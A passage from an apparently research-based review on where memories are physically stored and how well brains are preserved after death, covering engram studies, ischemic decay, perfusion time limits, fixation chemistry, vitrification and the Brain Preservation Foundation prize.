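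Capacity is also a problem, because a human brain has roughly 3,000 synapses for every neuron and the tags in a neuron's nucleus apply to the whole cell. Poo and colleagues cite evidence that learning different motor tasks changes different sets of spines, so something must track which synapses to change. Two of the forum's contributors, Andrii Rudenko and Li-Huei Tsai, propose that tags prime certain genes during learning, and that recall later switches those genes on to supply proteins to individual synapses. In that case the tags would help maintain a memory whose details are stored elsewhere.

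Recent work is consistent with such a supporting role. *Rejuvenating neurons restores learning and memory in mice*, by Papageorgiou, reports that Berdugo-Vega, Gräff and colleagues (2026) briefly switched on three genes that partly reset a cell's gene regulation. They did this only in engram cells, and the mice's memory improved. If the tags themselves stored detailed memories, one might have expected a reset to damage those memories, although a partial reset could have left the important tags in place.

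The evidence also suggests that myelin and the extracellular matrix support memory more than they store it. In *Motor skill learning requires active central myelination* (2014), McKenzie and colleagues stopped adult mice from making new myelin-producing cells, and the mice struggled to learn to run on a wheel with unevenly spaced rungs. Mice that had learned to use the wheel before the cells were blocked could still use it. Given this result, Song's claim that long-range connections don't change in response to learning is too strong. This may matter little for preservation, because myelin shows up clearly in fixed tissue.

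The extracellular matrix forms dense nets around some neurons. Gogolla and colleagues, in *Perineuronal nets protect fear memories from erasure* (2009), dissolved these nets in the amygdala of adult mice. A kind of retraining that normally only suppresses fears could then erase fears the mice learned after the nets were dissolved. The chemist Roger Tsien proposed in 2013 that very old memories might consist of the pattern of holes in the nets, because the nets could outlast the proteins in synapses, but this is still a hypothesis.

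To read a memory, researchers have to know which of these candidates to measure, but they can preserve a brain without knowing which is right, as long as the method keeps all of them.

### Switching a memory on and reading it

In the tagging experiments, researchers tag whichever cells are active at the right time and later make those cells fire together. The mouse's own brain then turns this activity into fear, so the researchers don't have to read the memory, and neuroscientists can't yet do so. Similarly, someone who presses play on a tape recorder learns that the tape holds a recording, but couldn't name the song by looking at the magnetic pattern.

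The same is true of writing memories. Song cites a 2019 experiment by Vetere and colleagues that gave mice a memory of a smell they had never encountered. The researchers stimulated the nerve fibres that normally respond to the smell, together with fibres that signal reward or punishment, and the mice later sought out or avoided the real smell. This comes closer to passing the fourth test than the amygdala experiment, but they only reproduced the brain activity of learning. The brain made the physical changes itself, so the researchers didn't need to know what those changes were.

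Researchers do decode information from living brains. In the hibernation study, Lin and colleagues used a statistical program to work out a mouse's path from the firing of its neurons. Such a program learns what each neuron's activity means by comparing recordings with the animal's actual position. A fixed brain has no activity to record and no behaviour to compare it with, so researchers have to infer what each neuron represents from its connections and chemistry, using general rules learned from other brains.

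### An engram under the electron microscope

Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed study so far of the structure of a known memory, *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*. They used the same kind of fear training and tagged neurons with an enzyme that leaves a dark stain visible under an electron microscope. A drug given 30 minutes after training made the tagging permanent. About 9 percent of neurons in the regions they studied, CA3 and CA1, carried the tag, compared with about 2.5 percent in mice that received the drug without training.

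A week later the researchers fixed the brains and imaged blocks of CA1, where axons from CA3 meet the dendrites of CA1 neurons. Each block was about 110,000 cubic micrometres and contained around 200,000 synapses. Image-recognition software traced the cells, and the team compared tagged axons and dendrites with neighbouring untagged ones. They did this in three trained mice and in two that had explored the same box without shocks.

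Uytiepo and colleagues didn't find the stronger connections between neurons active together during learning that the psychologist Donald Hebb's classic 1949 theory predicts. About 85 percent of the terminals on tagged axons contacted untagged dendrites, and the pattern for untagged axons was much the same. Tagged and untagged dendrites also had nearly identical numbers of spines.

The axons had changed, though. Tagged axons had about 1.6 times as many multisynaptic boutons as untagged axons, and 26 percent of these boutons contacted more than two spines, compared with 11 percent on untagged axons. The terminals of tagged axons were about 1.8 times as large as others, and the spines facing them about 1.3 times as large, whether or not the receiving neuron was tagged. Tagged axons did not differ in these ways in the mice that had explored the box without shocks. Multisynaptic boutons also seemed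 to protect spines in the hibernation study, which makes them an interesting lead, although both studies were of the mouse hippocampus.

The lack of preferential wiring conflicts with Ryan and colleagues' finding that tagged cells connected preferentially to each other. The two teams studied different pairs of regions and used different methods, and either difference could explain the disagreement. For example, if learning switches silent synapses on, electrical recordings would detect new connections where microscopy showed none.

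In the same study, the structural measurements missed a change in how easily neurons fire. When the team recorded from living slices, tagged CA1 neurons needed more current to fire than their untagged neighbours, but electron microscopy showed no corresponding difference in the number or spacing of spines on their dendrites. The change probably lies in the ion channels, which the images don't identify.

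These findings suggest that a single spine or axon terminal would be only weak evidence of an engram in an unlabelled brain, because their sizes vary so much. By a rough calculation from the published distributions, a random spine facing a tagged axon is larger than a random spine facing an untagged one only about 61 percent of the time, when both are on untagged dendrites. For axon terminals the figure is about 70 percent, and chance would give 50. Combining many terminals along the same axon would do better, but even a perfect method would identify only the cells that took part in some frightening experience, not what the mouse was afraid of.

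### The prize for reading a memory

Aspirational Neuroscience, a community of neuroscientists run by Kenneth Hayworth, has offered $100,000 for doing this. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Neocortical synaptic engrams for remote contextual memories* (2025), a page for the community's journal club, describes the task as decoding "a non-trivial memory from a static map of synaptic connectivity". The prize tests the synaptic theory as well as microscopy, because a winning entry would show that a map of synapses is enough to decode at least one memory.

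Nobody has won the grand prize, as far as public announcements show. In November 2025, at the annual Society for Neuroscience meeting, the organisers gave four $25,000 awards for papers they judged to be progress towards the goal. The Carboncopies Foundation, in its newsletter *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), describes the grand prize as still to be won and hopes for a winner within a few years.

The organisers haven't settled what "non-trivial" means. Their 2019 prize document gives a mouse's fear of a particular sound as an example of a simple memory that would count. At the 2025 meeting, participants asked where to set the threshold and whether an entry would have to reconstruct the circuit that the brain itself uses to read the memory. Carboncopies and the Brain Preservation Foundation are now writing example studies to clarify the criteria. They also plan to provide simulated brains in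 which the correct answer is known, so that researchers can test their methods.

A comparison with sea slugs helps show why a threshold is necessary. In 1983 Craig Bailey and Mary Chen reported that slugs trained to overreact to touch had more and larger sites for releasing neurotransmitter at the relevant synapses, while slugs trained to ignore touch had fewer and smaller ones. One could probably guess the training of a new slug from the same experiment by looking at its synapses, but only after seeing other trained slugs, and the choice would be between two or three known possibilities. Identifying the feared sound is harder because it could be one of many.

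A mouse's learned fear of a tone is also a sensible target, because the brain's hearing pathways are laid out roughly by pitch. In principle, a researcher could find the unusually strong synapses on neurons in the amygdala, trace their axons back to the auditory regions, and work out from the position of the source cells which pitch the mouse had learned to fear. That would require a map traceable across several brain regions and a way to identify the strengthened synapses without a tag. The distributions from Uytiepo and colleagues suggest that identifying them is difficult, at least in the hippocampus, though it might be easier in a circuit where each neuron's inputs are better understood.

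Researchers have already used the fruit fly's wiring to predict some of what its visual circuits do, such as detecting motion. Those abilities are common to the whole species, whereas the prize requires something an individual learned. Uytiepo and colleagues came closer, because the structure they found comes from learning. But they had marked the relevant cells while the mice were alive, and they knew what the mice had learned before they looked.

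## What is damaged between death and preservation

The patients who kept their memories through surgical circulatory arrest had their brains cooled first. In most deaths, blood flow stops while the brain is still at about 37 °C. At that temperature, ischemia (the loss of blood flow) breaks down brain tissue and closes the small blood vessels that a preservation team would use to deliver fixative.

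### From seconds to days

A brain without blood flow uses up its oxygen within seconds, and consciousness and large-scale electrical activity stop at about the same time. Its glucose and its ATP, the molecule that powers most of what cells do, run out within minutes. Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019) write in *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem* that if the flow doesn't return, the pumps that keep sodium out of neurons fail and the neurons depolarize, losing the voltage across their membranes. Glutamate, the main chemical that neurons use to excite each other, builds up outside the cells to toxic levels.

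Cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid that surrounds the brain, also starts to enter the tissue two or three minutes after the heart stops, and the inflow peaks at around seven minutes, according to research cited in *Mechanical perfusion in brain banking* (Garrood, Keberle and colleagues, 2025). Much of the fluid collects in astrocytes, a type of glial cell whose branches wrap around blood vessels.

None of this immediately cuts an axon or removes a synapse, but it can change how the tissue looks. Chilled brain slices lost many of their spines within 20 minutes because their sodium pumps were failing, so a warm brain without blood flow might also lose visible spines. Once the brain was fixed, they could not grow back.

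Over the following hours the brain digests itself, a process called autolysis. Enzymes that living cells keep in check break down proteins and membranes, and fluid spreads into the gaps. The table combines results from pigs and human brain donors.

| Time without blood flow | What happens | Wiring | Synapses | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Electrical activity stops | Unchanged | Stop signalling | Almost unchanged |
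| Minutes | ATP runs out, cells swell, small vessels narrow | Probably continuous, but distorted | Mostly intact | Ions and glutamate leave their normal places |
| About 1 hour (pigs) | Some membranes break | Early damage | Still full of vesicles, the packets that hold neurotransmitter | An enzyme involved in cell death is active |
| 10 hours (pigs, room temperature) | Neurons shrink and fall apart | Fewer bundles of axons | Many vesicles gone | Proteins break down |
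| 1 to 4 days (humans, mostly refrigerated) | Unclear gaps appear between cells | Larger axons continuous, thin ones often hard to follow | Still recognizable | Some structural proteins still stain well |

The human brains in the last row look better than the pig brains in the row above, although much more time passed between death and preservation. Refrigeration probably explains much of the difference, because cold slows the enzymes that break down tissue.

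### How the small vessels close

A pump can spread fixative through a whole brain quickly only if the capillaries are open. In 1968 Ames and colleagues stopped the blood flow to rabbits' brains for up to 15 minutes and then pumped in a suspension of carbon particles. In some animals, up to 95 percent of the brain received no carbon. This failure of flow to return is called "no-reflow".

McKenzie, de Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain*, attribute it to four main causes:

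- **Blockage.** Red blood cells settle and stack together like coins. Flowing fluid can break up these stacks, but a slow death also produces true clots that stick to the vessel walls.
- **Swelling.** The cells lining the capillaries bulge inwards, while swollen astrocytes squeeze from outside.
- **Contraction.** Muscle-like cells around the vessels tighten. In mice, the small rings of muscle at the entrances to capillaries narrowed from about 5 micrometres to 4 within minutes of cardiac arrest, and to 1.5 over the next 25 minutes. A simple fluid's resistance rises with the fourth power of the narrowing, so flow through that point would become more than 100 times harder.
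- **Leakage.** The vessel walls eventually break down. Pumping then pushes fluid out into the tissue, and the resulting swelling squeezes the remaining vessels shut.

It isn't clear how much each of these contributes. Preventing clots alone probably wouldn't solve the problem, because blood thinners do nothing about swelling.

Some no-reflow is reversible. After 15 minutes without blood flow, carbon failed to fill 44 percent of the brain in one group of rabbits. When the researchers restored normal blood flow for two hours before testing with carbon, it failed to fill only 5 percent. But cats whose hearts had stopped for 15 or 30 minutes showed no significant improvement during half an hour of restored circulation. A preservation team can't easily wait for this recovery, because tissue that fluid hasn't reached keeps decaying.

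### Is there a time limit?

Nectome, Song's company, has proposed the strictest time limits. In rats, Song reported "textbook-quality" preservation when perfusion began within 12 minutes of death. After longer delays, segments of blood vessel failed to fill. In pigs, Song, LaVergne and Wróbel reported one success after 13.8 minutes without blood flow and two failures, after 18.3 and 22.8 minutes. They concluded that the window for successful preservation is about 14 minutes.

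Three pigs are too few to locate the limit precisely. It could lie anywhere between 13.8 and 18.3 minutes and could differ between animals. These limits also apply to one method, in which the animals receive a blood thinner before death.

In *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* (August 2026), Kalfus, Ward and colleagues reviewed 60 studies with 192 study arms, or groups of subjects tested under the same conditions. Nearly all the subjects were animals that had gone without blood flow for 1 to 60 minutes. Longer delays clearly made perfusion worse, but they found no consistent point at which it suddenly failed.

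After 15 minutes without blood flow, carbon reached between about 5 and 90 percent of the brain, depending on the study. In some experiments where the animal's own blood returned, flow reached nearly the whole brain even after 30 to 60 minutes. Kalfus and colleagues think that differences in method explain most of this variation. Carbon shows gaps in flow through single capillaries that coarser measurements miss, and it can block vessels even in animals that never lost blood flow.

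Studies that varied only the delay were more consistent. In one, perfusion filled rabbits' brains completely after a delay of less than 5 minutes, but missed about half the brain after 15 minutes and about 60 percent after 30. Another group measured the pressure needed to reach the whole brain. After 5 minutes, 22 mmHg, about a quarter of normal blood pressure, reached 95 percent of it. Filling the whole brain took more than about 50 mmHg after 10 minutes, 70 after 15 and 103 after 30. Whether a brain counts as "perfusable" after 15 minutes therefore depends partly on the perfusion pressure.

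A gradual decline can also look sudden when researchers judge brains against a cutoff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of the brain that fluid can reach falls steadily from 100 to 60 percent over half an hour. If 90 percent counts as adequate, every brain passes until 7.5 minutes and fails afterwards. Whole brain emulation needs a stricter standard, since missing a tenth of the brain could mean losing the connections made by some 25 trillion synapses. Nectome's limits and the review may therefore both be right. Perfusion may get worse gradually, while nearly complete preservation with one particular method stops being possible after 12 to 18 minutes.

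Kalfus and colleagues are also highly confident that nobody has yet replicated a protocol that reliably perfuses nearly all of the brain in nearly every animal after any given delay. This applies to both Nectome's window and the more optimistic results.

All four reviewers work for organizations involved in brain preservation. Devin Ward works at Nectome, and Borys Wróbel co-wrote the pig study. Nectome sells a procedure designed around a short window after death, whereas Apex Neuroscience, where the other two work, banks brains that often arrive hours or days later. Nectome would benefit more from a strict limit and Apex from a gradual decline, so the reviewers' agreement is mildly reassuring, though independent replication would be much better evidence.

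Perfusion fails in patches, often worst in the cerebellum and in deep areas such as the thalamus. One study also found gaps in the hippocampus. Redundancy among synapses can't protect a memory from this kind of failure.

Cooling also seems to extend the window a great deal. In one experiment, piglets cooled to 18 °C before an hour without circulation had measurable flow in every brain region afterwards. The search by Kalfus and colleagues missed nearly all the research on deep cooling during surgery, so their review can't be used to estimate how long a cold brain stays perfusable.

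### What BrainEx restored after four hours

The most surprising evidence about longer delays comes from BrainEx, a system Vrselja and colleagues built at Yale. They obtained the heads of young pigs from slaughterhouses, isolated the brains and connected them to a pump four hours after death. For six hours they circulated a cell-free fluid that carried oxygen on hemoglobin and contained drugs to limit swelling, cell death and neural activity.

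The treated brains regained a good deal of function. Fluid flowed through their small vessels, which widened in response to a drug. The brains used oxygen and glucose, and their glia responded to an injected bacterial toxin with inflammation. After the researchers cut slices from the hippocampus and washed out the drugs, individual neurons fired and signals still crossed some synapses. Synapses in the treated brains held about as many vesicles as synapses in brains collected an hour after death.

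The brains didn't regain organized electrical activity. Surface electrodes recorded a flat signal throughout, so nothing suggested awareness. The drugs that suppress neural activity may have contributed to the flat signal, and Vrselja and colleagues don't know whether a longer run without them would have produced activity. They had anaesthetics ready to prevent awareness if any appeared.

BrainEx shows that cells die more slowly than the 12-minute limit might suggest, and that no-reflow depends on the fluid pumped through the vessels. An ordinary salt solution destroyed the tissue and had stopped flowing altogether by six hours. The animals had the advantage of being young, though, and the slaughterhouses had killed them by bleeding, which probably left less blood to clog their vessels.

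The electron microscope images are less encouraging for preservation because they showed broken membranes and bubble-like spaces in every group, including the brains collected after only one hour. Nobody traced the wiring or tested whether particular synapses had kept their strength. A neuron can recover its ability to fire after losing some of its connections, so these results don't show that the pigs' memories survived.

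### Human brains after hours and days

In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, Song describes perfusing the body of a 46-year-old man about 90 minutes after he died. He had ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles, and had chosen an assisted death. Song calls the man's brain the best-preserved whole human brain they have seen. But fluid had collected around the capillaries, the fine structure between cells looked blurred, and some regions had received no fixative. Hayworth reviewed images from a well-perfused region and didn't think the tissue was traceable. Song reports the same result for every other human brain they preserved after an appreciable delay.

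That result comes from one company's method, so brain banks provide a comparison. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating ultrastructural preservation quality in banked brain tissue*, examined nine human brains and one dog's brain, preserved between 1.5 and 96 hours after death. They looked for pale areas between cells where they couldn't make out membranes, which they called "ambiguous interstitial zones". In the annotated images, these zones covered an average of 15 percent of the cortex and 29 percent of the thalamus. In healthy living brain tissue, about 20 percent of the volume also lies between cells, so the size of these zones alone doesn't prove damage. The team therefore also graded whether the surrounding membranes looked intact.

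The amount of damage did not closely track the delay between death and preservation. None of the five cortex images from a donor preserved after 72 hours showed this kind of damage, but two of five from a donor preserved after 2.5 hours did. All ten images of the two donors' thalami showed it. The study found no significant correlation between delay and damage, but it included so few brains that it could easily have missed one.

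How a person died may explain some of the variation in damage. The donor with the clean cortex after 72 hours had died of a heart attack, while the donor preserved after 2.5 hours had died of "failure to thrive", which usually means a long decline. A slow death can damage vessels before the heart stops. But another donor who died of heart problems had damage in every image after 36 hours.

Synapses held up better than the axons and dendrites that connect them. In thin stacks of images from three brains, Garrood and colleagues could follow every synapse they found, and in two of the brains they could also follow some of the axons and dendrites leading away from the synapses. But the stacks were less than a micrometre deep, and an axon can run for centimetres. *Expansion microscopy of banked brain tissue* (McKenzie, Keberle and colleagues, 2026) examined eight brains preserved between 40 minutes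 and 91 hours after death. It found synapses in all of them, along with empty spaces that were larger and more common after longer delays. The two brains with the shortest delays came from dogs, and the shortest human delay was 4.25 hours, so the study doesn't show what a human brain looks like after 40 minutes.

A well-preserved synapse is of little use to an emulation if nobody can tell which neurons it joined.

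In the largest human series, which tested delivery of the fixative, Garrood and colleagues pumped formalin into the brains of 77 body donors after an average delay of about 37 hours. Perfusion was patchy in nearly every brain. In some tissue the larger vessels were clear while the capillaries beside them were still full of blood cells, so a brain that looked well perfused from outside might not be. Swelling pushed tissue out through the base of the skull in 14 of the 66 cases where the team recorded whether this happened.

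Longer delays meant worse perfusion, but delay accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how the brains looked from outside. Some brains still took up fixative in places after six to eight days, so vessels don't all close permanently within minutes, though the tissue may no longer be traceable when the fixative arrives.

Assisted dying can shorten the delay between death and preservation, but it doesn't guarantee a short one. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman in her early fifties with ALS who asked a German hospital to preserve her brain. German law treats assisted suicide as a non-natural death, which doctors must report to the police. The hospital cooled her body within six hours of her death but could fix her brain only after 20. A small sample from the back of the brain still showed synapses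 and vesicles, but with many bubble-like spaces around them. In two similar cases the delay exceeded 24 hours, and the decay was visible to the naked eye.

### Could anyone reconstruct damaged tissue?

Information missing from an electron microscope image may still be present in the preserved brain. Membranes show up in these images mainly because a heavy metal, osmium, binds to their fats. If fluid has spread the remaining molecules too thinly, they may not hold enough stain to be visible, or they may wash out while technicians prepare the sample. Better chemistry could then recover some of the missing information.

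McKenzie, Keberle and colleagues tried to test this with expansion microscopy, which can stain proteins instead of fats. They still saw empty spaces, and thought most were swollen astrocytes. Their method doesn't show clearly whether a membrane surrounds a space, so they couldn't tell whether the spaces were the same ambiguous zones.

Larger axons are less damaged. Under a light microscope, a stain for a protein in their internal skeleton showed continuous axons even in brains preserved more than 60 hours after death. The thinnest axons are the main concern, because they make up much of the wiring and are the hardest to follow.

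Suppose ten thin axons enter a damaged patch and ten leave it, and everything between has dissolved. There are about 3.6 million ways to connect them. If the broken ends were identical, the remains would look the same whichever way the axons had been connected, and the information would be lost. Real axons differ in thickness, direction and chemistry, which would rule out most of the possibilities. McKenzie, Keberle and colleagues labeled γ-protocadherins, surface proteins that neurons carry in different combinations. In principle, these combinations could help match the broken ends, but the antibody they used binds to the whole protein family, so the method can't yet distinguish one combination from another.

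Damage after death doesn't seem to follow a predictable pattern, which makes swelling much harder to undo. Garrood and colleagues think any correction would have to model how dying tissue decays, and they doubt that existing methods for correcting shrunken tissue would be enough. Nobody has yet reconstructed the wiring of a decayed region and checked it against the original. An animal experiment could do this by imaging some neurons before death, delaying fixation and then having someone who hasn't seen the first images trace the same neurons.

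### People who die unexpectedly

These findings are bad news for anyone who hopes to have their brain preserved after a sudden death. A person who collapses at home may lie undiscovered for hours, and an ambulance crew will try to revive them before anyone declares them dead. Late chest compressions move very little blood to the brain. In one rabbit experiment, compressions produced 28 percent of normal flow when they began after one minute, 2 percent after seven minutes, and no measurable flow after nine.

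Arranging the procedure takes time even when people plan ahead. *Ex vivo, in situ perfusion protocol for human brain fixation* describes a Spanish anatomy programme where the delay after death averaged seven hours despite an agreement with a local funeral company.

One advantage of sudden death is that the blood tends to stay more liquid, and there is no long decline during which clots can form. When someone dies slowly in a hospice, a preservation team may be waiting at the bedside, but weeks of illness and hours of failing circulation may already have damaged the person's vessels. Song once hoped that a two-hour window would allow preservation in hospices, but gave up the idea after seeing the electron microscope images. Nectome now relies on assisted dying, which lets a team prepare in advance and begin as soon as a doctor declares death. This excludes people who die unexpectedly or live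 where assisted dying is illegal.

Rapid cooling might help some of them, since it slows decay and seems to keep vessels open. But the good results come from animals that researchers cooled before blood flow stopped, and a human head cools slowly after that point. For now, if a person dies suddenly and their brain isn't fixed for hours, many synapses will probably still be recognizable, but there will be no complete record of what they connected. Emulating that person would require filling in the missing wiring, which nobody has shown how to do.

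## How brains are preserved and what each method keeps

After death, chemical reactions break down the brain. Preservation teams can use aldehydes to lock the tissue's proteins in place, or cold to slow the reactions almost to a halt. Cold alone doesn't work because ice tears cells apart, and the antifreeze that prevents ice can also damage the tissue as it enters.

### What aldehydes do to a cell

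Preservation teams mostly use two aldehydes, formaldehyde (called formalin when dissolved in water) and glutaraldehyde. Both react with amines, nitrogen-containing groups on nearly all proteins, and one molecule can link two proteins by reacting with both. Formaldehyde spreads through tissue faster because it is smaller, but its links form slowly and some later break. Glutaraldehyde has a reactive group at each end and links proteins faster and more permanently.

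Cells are so crowded with protein that the links glutaraldehyde forms between proteins turn the cell's interior into a gel within about two minutes of the chemical entering. The enzymes that would digest the cell stop working, and receptors and ion channels stay close to where they were. Laboratories have found similar amounts of protein in fixed and fresh-frozen animal tissue, including proteins with the phosphate tags that cells use as switches. These bulk measurements show that the molecules are still in the sample, but not that each one stayed at its own synapse.

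Aldehydes hold other molecules less firmly. Most of the fats in cell membranes have no amine to react with, so they stay in place mainly because the gel surrounds them. The neurotransmitter glutamate has an amine, and glutaraldehyde can bind it to nearby proteins. Acetylcholine, another neurotransmitter, has no suitable amine and may wash away. Ions leak across the membranes until the differences in concentration between the inside and outside of the cell disappear.

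Fixation also changes the tissue's shape. Researchers have measured this by comparing fixed mouse cortex with small pieces frozen too fast for ice to form. In ordinary fixed tissue, cells swell into the gaps between them, which shrink from around a fifth of the volume to a few percent. Astrocytes cover more of each synapse than in the frozen pieces. Spine heads keep their size, but the necks that join them to the dendrite widen. In frozen tissue the necks are about 30 percent thinner, which would roughly double their electrical resistance.

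A modeller could correct for this if every neck widened by the same proportion. The widening may be uneven, though, because larger spines have slightly wider necks in fixed tissue but not in frozen tissue. Head size, the usual proxy for a synapse's strength, seems to survive well.

### Soaking a brain in fixative

The simplest method is to take the brain out of the skull and put it in formalin. Brain banks have done this since the 1890s, and *Perfusion fixation in brain banking*, a systematic review, describes it as still routine for human brains. The formalin soaks in from the surface and can take weeks to reach the centre of a whole brain, so the deep regions keep decaying after the surface is fixed. Small, fresh pieces don't have this problem. Harvard's molecular and cellular biology department describes rapidly fixing samples from neurosurgery to get human tissue good enough for wiring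 maps.

Brains stored in fluid keep the shapes of their cells for decades, but their chemistry slowly changes. Links keep forming between proteins and eventually hide the sites that antibodies bind to, so the proteins are still there but harder to detect. Some fats and small molecules dissolve into the fluid, and the record of where they were is lost.

Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026), in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, tried to slow these changes by cooling the brains. They moved three fixed human brains through baths of increasingly concentrated ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of car antifreeze. The last bath was half ethylene glycol and also contained 30 percent sucrose. CT scans tracked the solution as it moved inward, and the scans stopped changing only after 276 days. Fatty white matter took much longer to fill than grey matter. Once this process was finished,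 a brain could be stored in a laboratory freezer at −20 °C without freezing solid.

An early trial with pieces of dog brain showed why the long soak matters. The team left the pieces in the final bath for only three days before putting them in the freezer. The grey matter looked no worse than unfrozen tissue, but the white matter was full of holes up to 10 micrometres wide, almost certainly caused by ice.

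For a second trial, the team roughly doubled the soaking time, added glutaraldehyde and removed the antifreeze more gradually. Two raters who didn't know which pieces had been in the freezer scored the electron microscope images from 1 (best) to 5. The stored pieces averaged 2.10 and the controls 2.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With six pieces in each group, all from one dog, the trial could have detected only large effects.

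Nobody has yet examined the three human brains with an electron microscope. One had no visible ice after two months in the freezer, but that is weak evidence that ice won't form over decades. The method can't undo earlier decay, and these brains reached the fixative 46 to 117 hours after death. But it doesn't depend on open blood vessels, so it suits the brains that banks usually receive.

### Pumping fixative through the vessels

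Perfusion is much faster than soaking because nearly every neuron lies within a few hundredths of a millimetre of a capillary. *Ex vivo, in situ perfusion protocol for human brain fixation* describes flushing out the blood with salt water, then pumping a 4 percent formaldehyde solution through the carotid arteries in the neck. The brain is then stored in the same way as after soaking and undergoes the same slow chemical changes.

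Perfusion fails wherever the vessels have closed. Swelling is one cause, and adding substances that draw water out of the tissue might reduce it. *Perfusion quality does not necessarily predict ultrastructural preservation after hyperosmotic brain perfusion* (Slaughter, Garrood and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of perfusing three human brains and one dog's brain with fixative containing mannitol, a sugar alcohol, and polyethylene glycol, a large polymer. The perfusion looked adequate or better to the naked eye and on scans, but electron microscopy showed that the cells had shrunk, their membranes were distorted and the gaps between them had widened. A second dog's brain, which received a stronger dose of mannitol and no polymer, had similar damage.

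Preservation teams usually judge their work by these large-scale signs because they can check them across a whole brain in an afternoon. Slaughter and colleagues show that fluid can reach every part of the brain and still ruin its fine structure.

### Vitrification without fixation

Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, the two largest cryonics organizations, store people in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Alcor pumps antifreeze into the brain and vitrifies it without chemically fixing it first. This leaves proteins in their natural state instead of bonding them together, which is why thin slices of brain tissue can work again after rewarming.

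Whole brains are harder because of the blood-brain barrier, the tightly sealed lining of the brain's vessels, which water crosses more easily than antifreeze. M22, the solution Alcor has used since 2005, has about 100 times the osmotic concentration of blood plasma. As it flows through the capillaries, it pulls water out of the brain faster than antifreeze can get in. According to *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, an analysis by Andrew McKenzie of Apex Neuroscience, the brain loses at least half its weight, and cryonics teams take this as a sign that the antifreeze has reached the whole brain.

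German and colleagues, who revived slices from vitrified mouse brains, found shrinkage hard to avoid. When they raised the antifreeze concentration gradually, the brains shrank to 45 percent of normal mass and gave no synaptic response. Starting at full strength left the brains at 56 percent. Alternating the antifreeze with a weaker solution kept them at normal size, but they then swelled when the team washed the antifreeze out, so the team accepted some shrinkage as a compromise.

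*Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification* (2026) examines how shrinkage affects the brain's fine structure. For this preprint, Gregory Fahy and colleagues at 21st Century Medicine, the company that developed M22, perfused rabbit brains with M22 for an hour, vitrified and rewarmed them, and fixed them while they were still shrunken. They found no ice damage and could see synapses and membranes, but the tissue was so compressed that it was hard to tell one axon or dendrite from the next.

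In other rabbits, Fahy's team partly washed out the M22 before fixing the brain. At a concentration of 5 moles per litre, the tissue was still badly shrunken. At 3 moles per litre, neurons regained recognizable shapes and synapses showed their vesicles, although odd white spaces ran through the cells. At 1 mole per litre, some neurons had burst, which the team attributes to washing too quickly. The team says it has since solved this problem, but the preprint doesn't include the data.

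The bursting matters a great deal for reviving a brain but less for scanning one, because a laboratory that only wanted to scan the tissue could fix it while it was still shrunken and rehydrate it afterwards. The more important problem is that compression can hide damage. Any breaks in the membranes made as water rushed out might be invisible until the tissue expanded again.

The preprint's human evidence comes from one man, the ageing researcher Stephen Coles, who had asked to have his brain included in the study. He died of cancer at 73, after about two days of low oxygen, and his brain spent three hours cold and without blood flow before perfusion began. The team perfused the brain with M22, then took small samples of cortex and kept them in liquid nitrogen for four years. Under the electron microscope, the shrunken samples showed synapses and mostly intact cells. After partial rehydration,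 neurons regained their normal shapes, but the team viewed those samples only with a light microscope, which can't show whether the wiring is traceable.

### Fixing first, then adding antifreeze

Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation avoids the shrinkage by fixing the brain first. Song and Fahy published the method in 2015, when Song worked at 21st Century Medicine. They pumped glutaraldehyde through the carotid arteries of a living, anaesthetized rabbit, which killed it and turned its cells to gel. Fixation had stopped decay, so they could take hours to raise the concentration of ethylene glycol to 65 percent. They then cooled the brain to −135 °C, which turned it to glass.

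The blood-brain barrier still caused trouble. Even very long perfusion left the brain dehydrated, and the method worked only after Song added a step that made the barrier leaky. Getting the method right in rabbits took about nine months, and adapting it to pigs took one day.

The table shows what each of the four methods keeps when it goes well. The entries on fats and small molecules are based on much less evidence than those on structure.

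| Feature | Soaking, then fluid storage | Perfusion, then fluid storage | Vitrification without fixation | Fixation, then antifreeze and cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Traceable in small fresh pieces, often not in whole human brains | Traceable | Visible in part, but too compressed to trace | Traceable in the samples that judges examined |
| Synapse size | Kept, with distortion from decay in deep regions | Kept, but spine necks widen | Shrunken, partly reversible | Kept, but spine necks widen |
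| Proteins and their modified forms | In place, but harder to label every year | In place, but harder to label every year | In place and not cross-linked | In place and cross-linked, with slower change in the cold |
| Lipids | Some lost over years | Some lost over years | Probably mostly kept | Mostly kept, with some clumping |
| Small molecules | Many wash out | Many wash out | Some wash out, cold holds the rest | Many wash out unless glutaraldehyde binds them |
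| Ion gradients | Lost | Lost | Disturbed, but slices can rebuild them | Lost |
| Extracellular space | Distorted | Mostly lost with ordinary fixatives | Distorted by shrinkage | Probably mostly lost |

*Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review, also considers embedding tissue in hard resin. Resin keeps ultrastructure very well, but it extracts fats, and nobody can get it into a whole brain without slicing the brain first.

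### How judges tested the rabbit and pig brains

Kenneth Hayworth co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2010, partly because he could not tell from the cryonics community's micrographs, which were single images of badly dehydrated tissue, whether vitrified tissue was traceable. The foundation offered $100,000, from a donor later identified as Saar Wilf, for preserving a large mammal's brain with its connectome intact and in a state likely to last more than 100 years. It offered a smaller prize for animals such as rabbits. Song and Fahy's rabbit brain won the smaller prize in 2016, worth $26,735 according to Newsweek, and the pig brain won the main prize in 2018.

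Hayworth spent three days at 21st Century Medicine while Song worked on the rabbit and the pig. He put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he wasn't watching them. He saw no ice damage as Song rewarmed and cut the pig's brain. He then cut and imaged samples himself in his own laboratory.

Hayworth used an ion beam to shave a few nanometres at a time off each sample and photographed each newly exposed surface with an electron microscope. The stacked photographs form a three-dimensional image in which a person can follow an axon. He and the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung traced neurons through these images and agreed that the entries had won.

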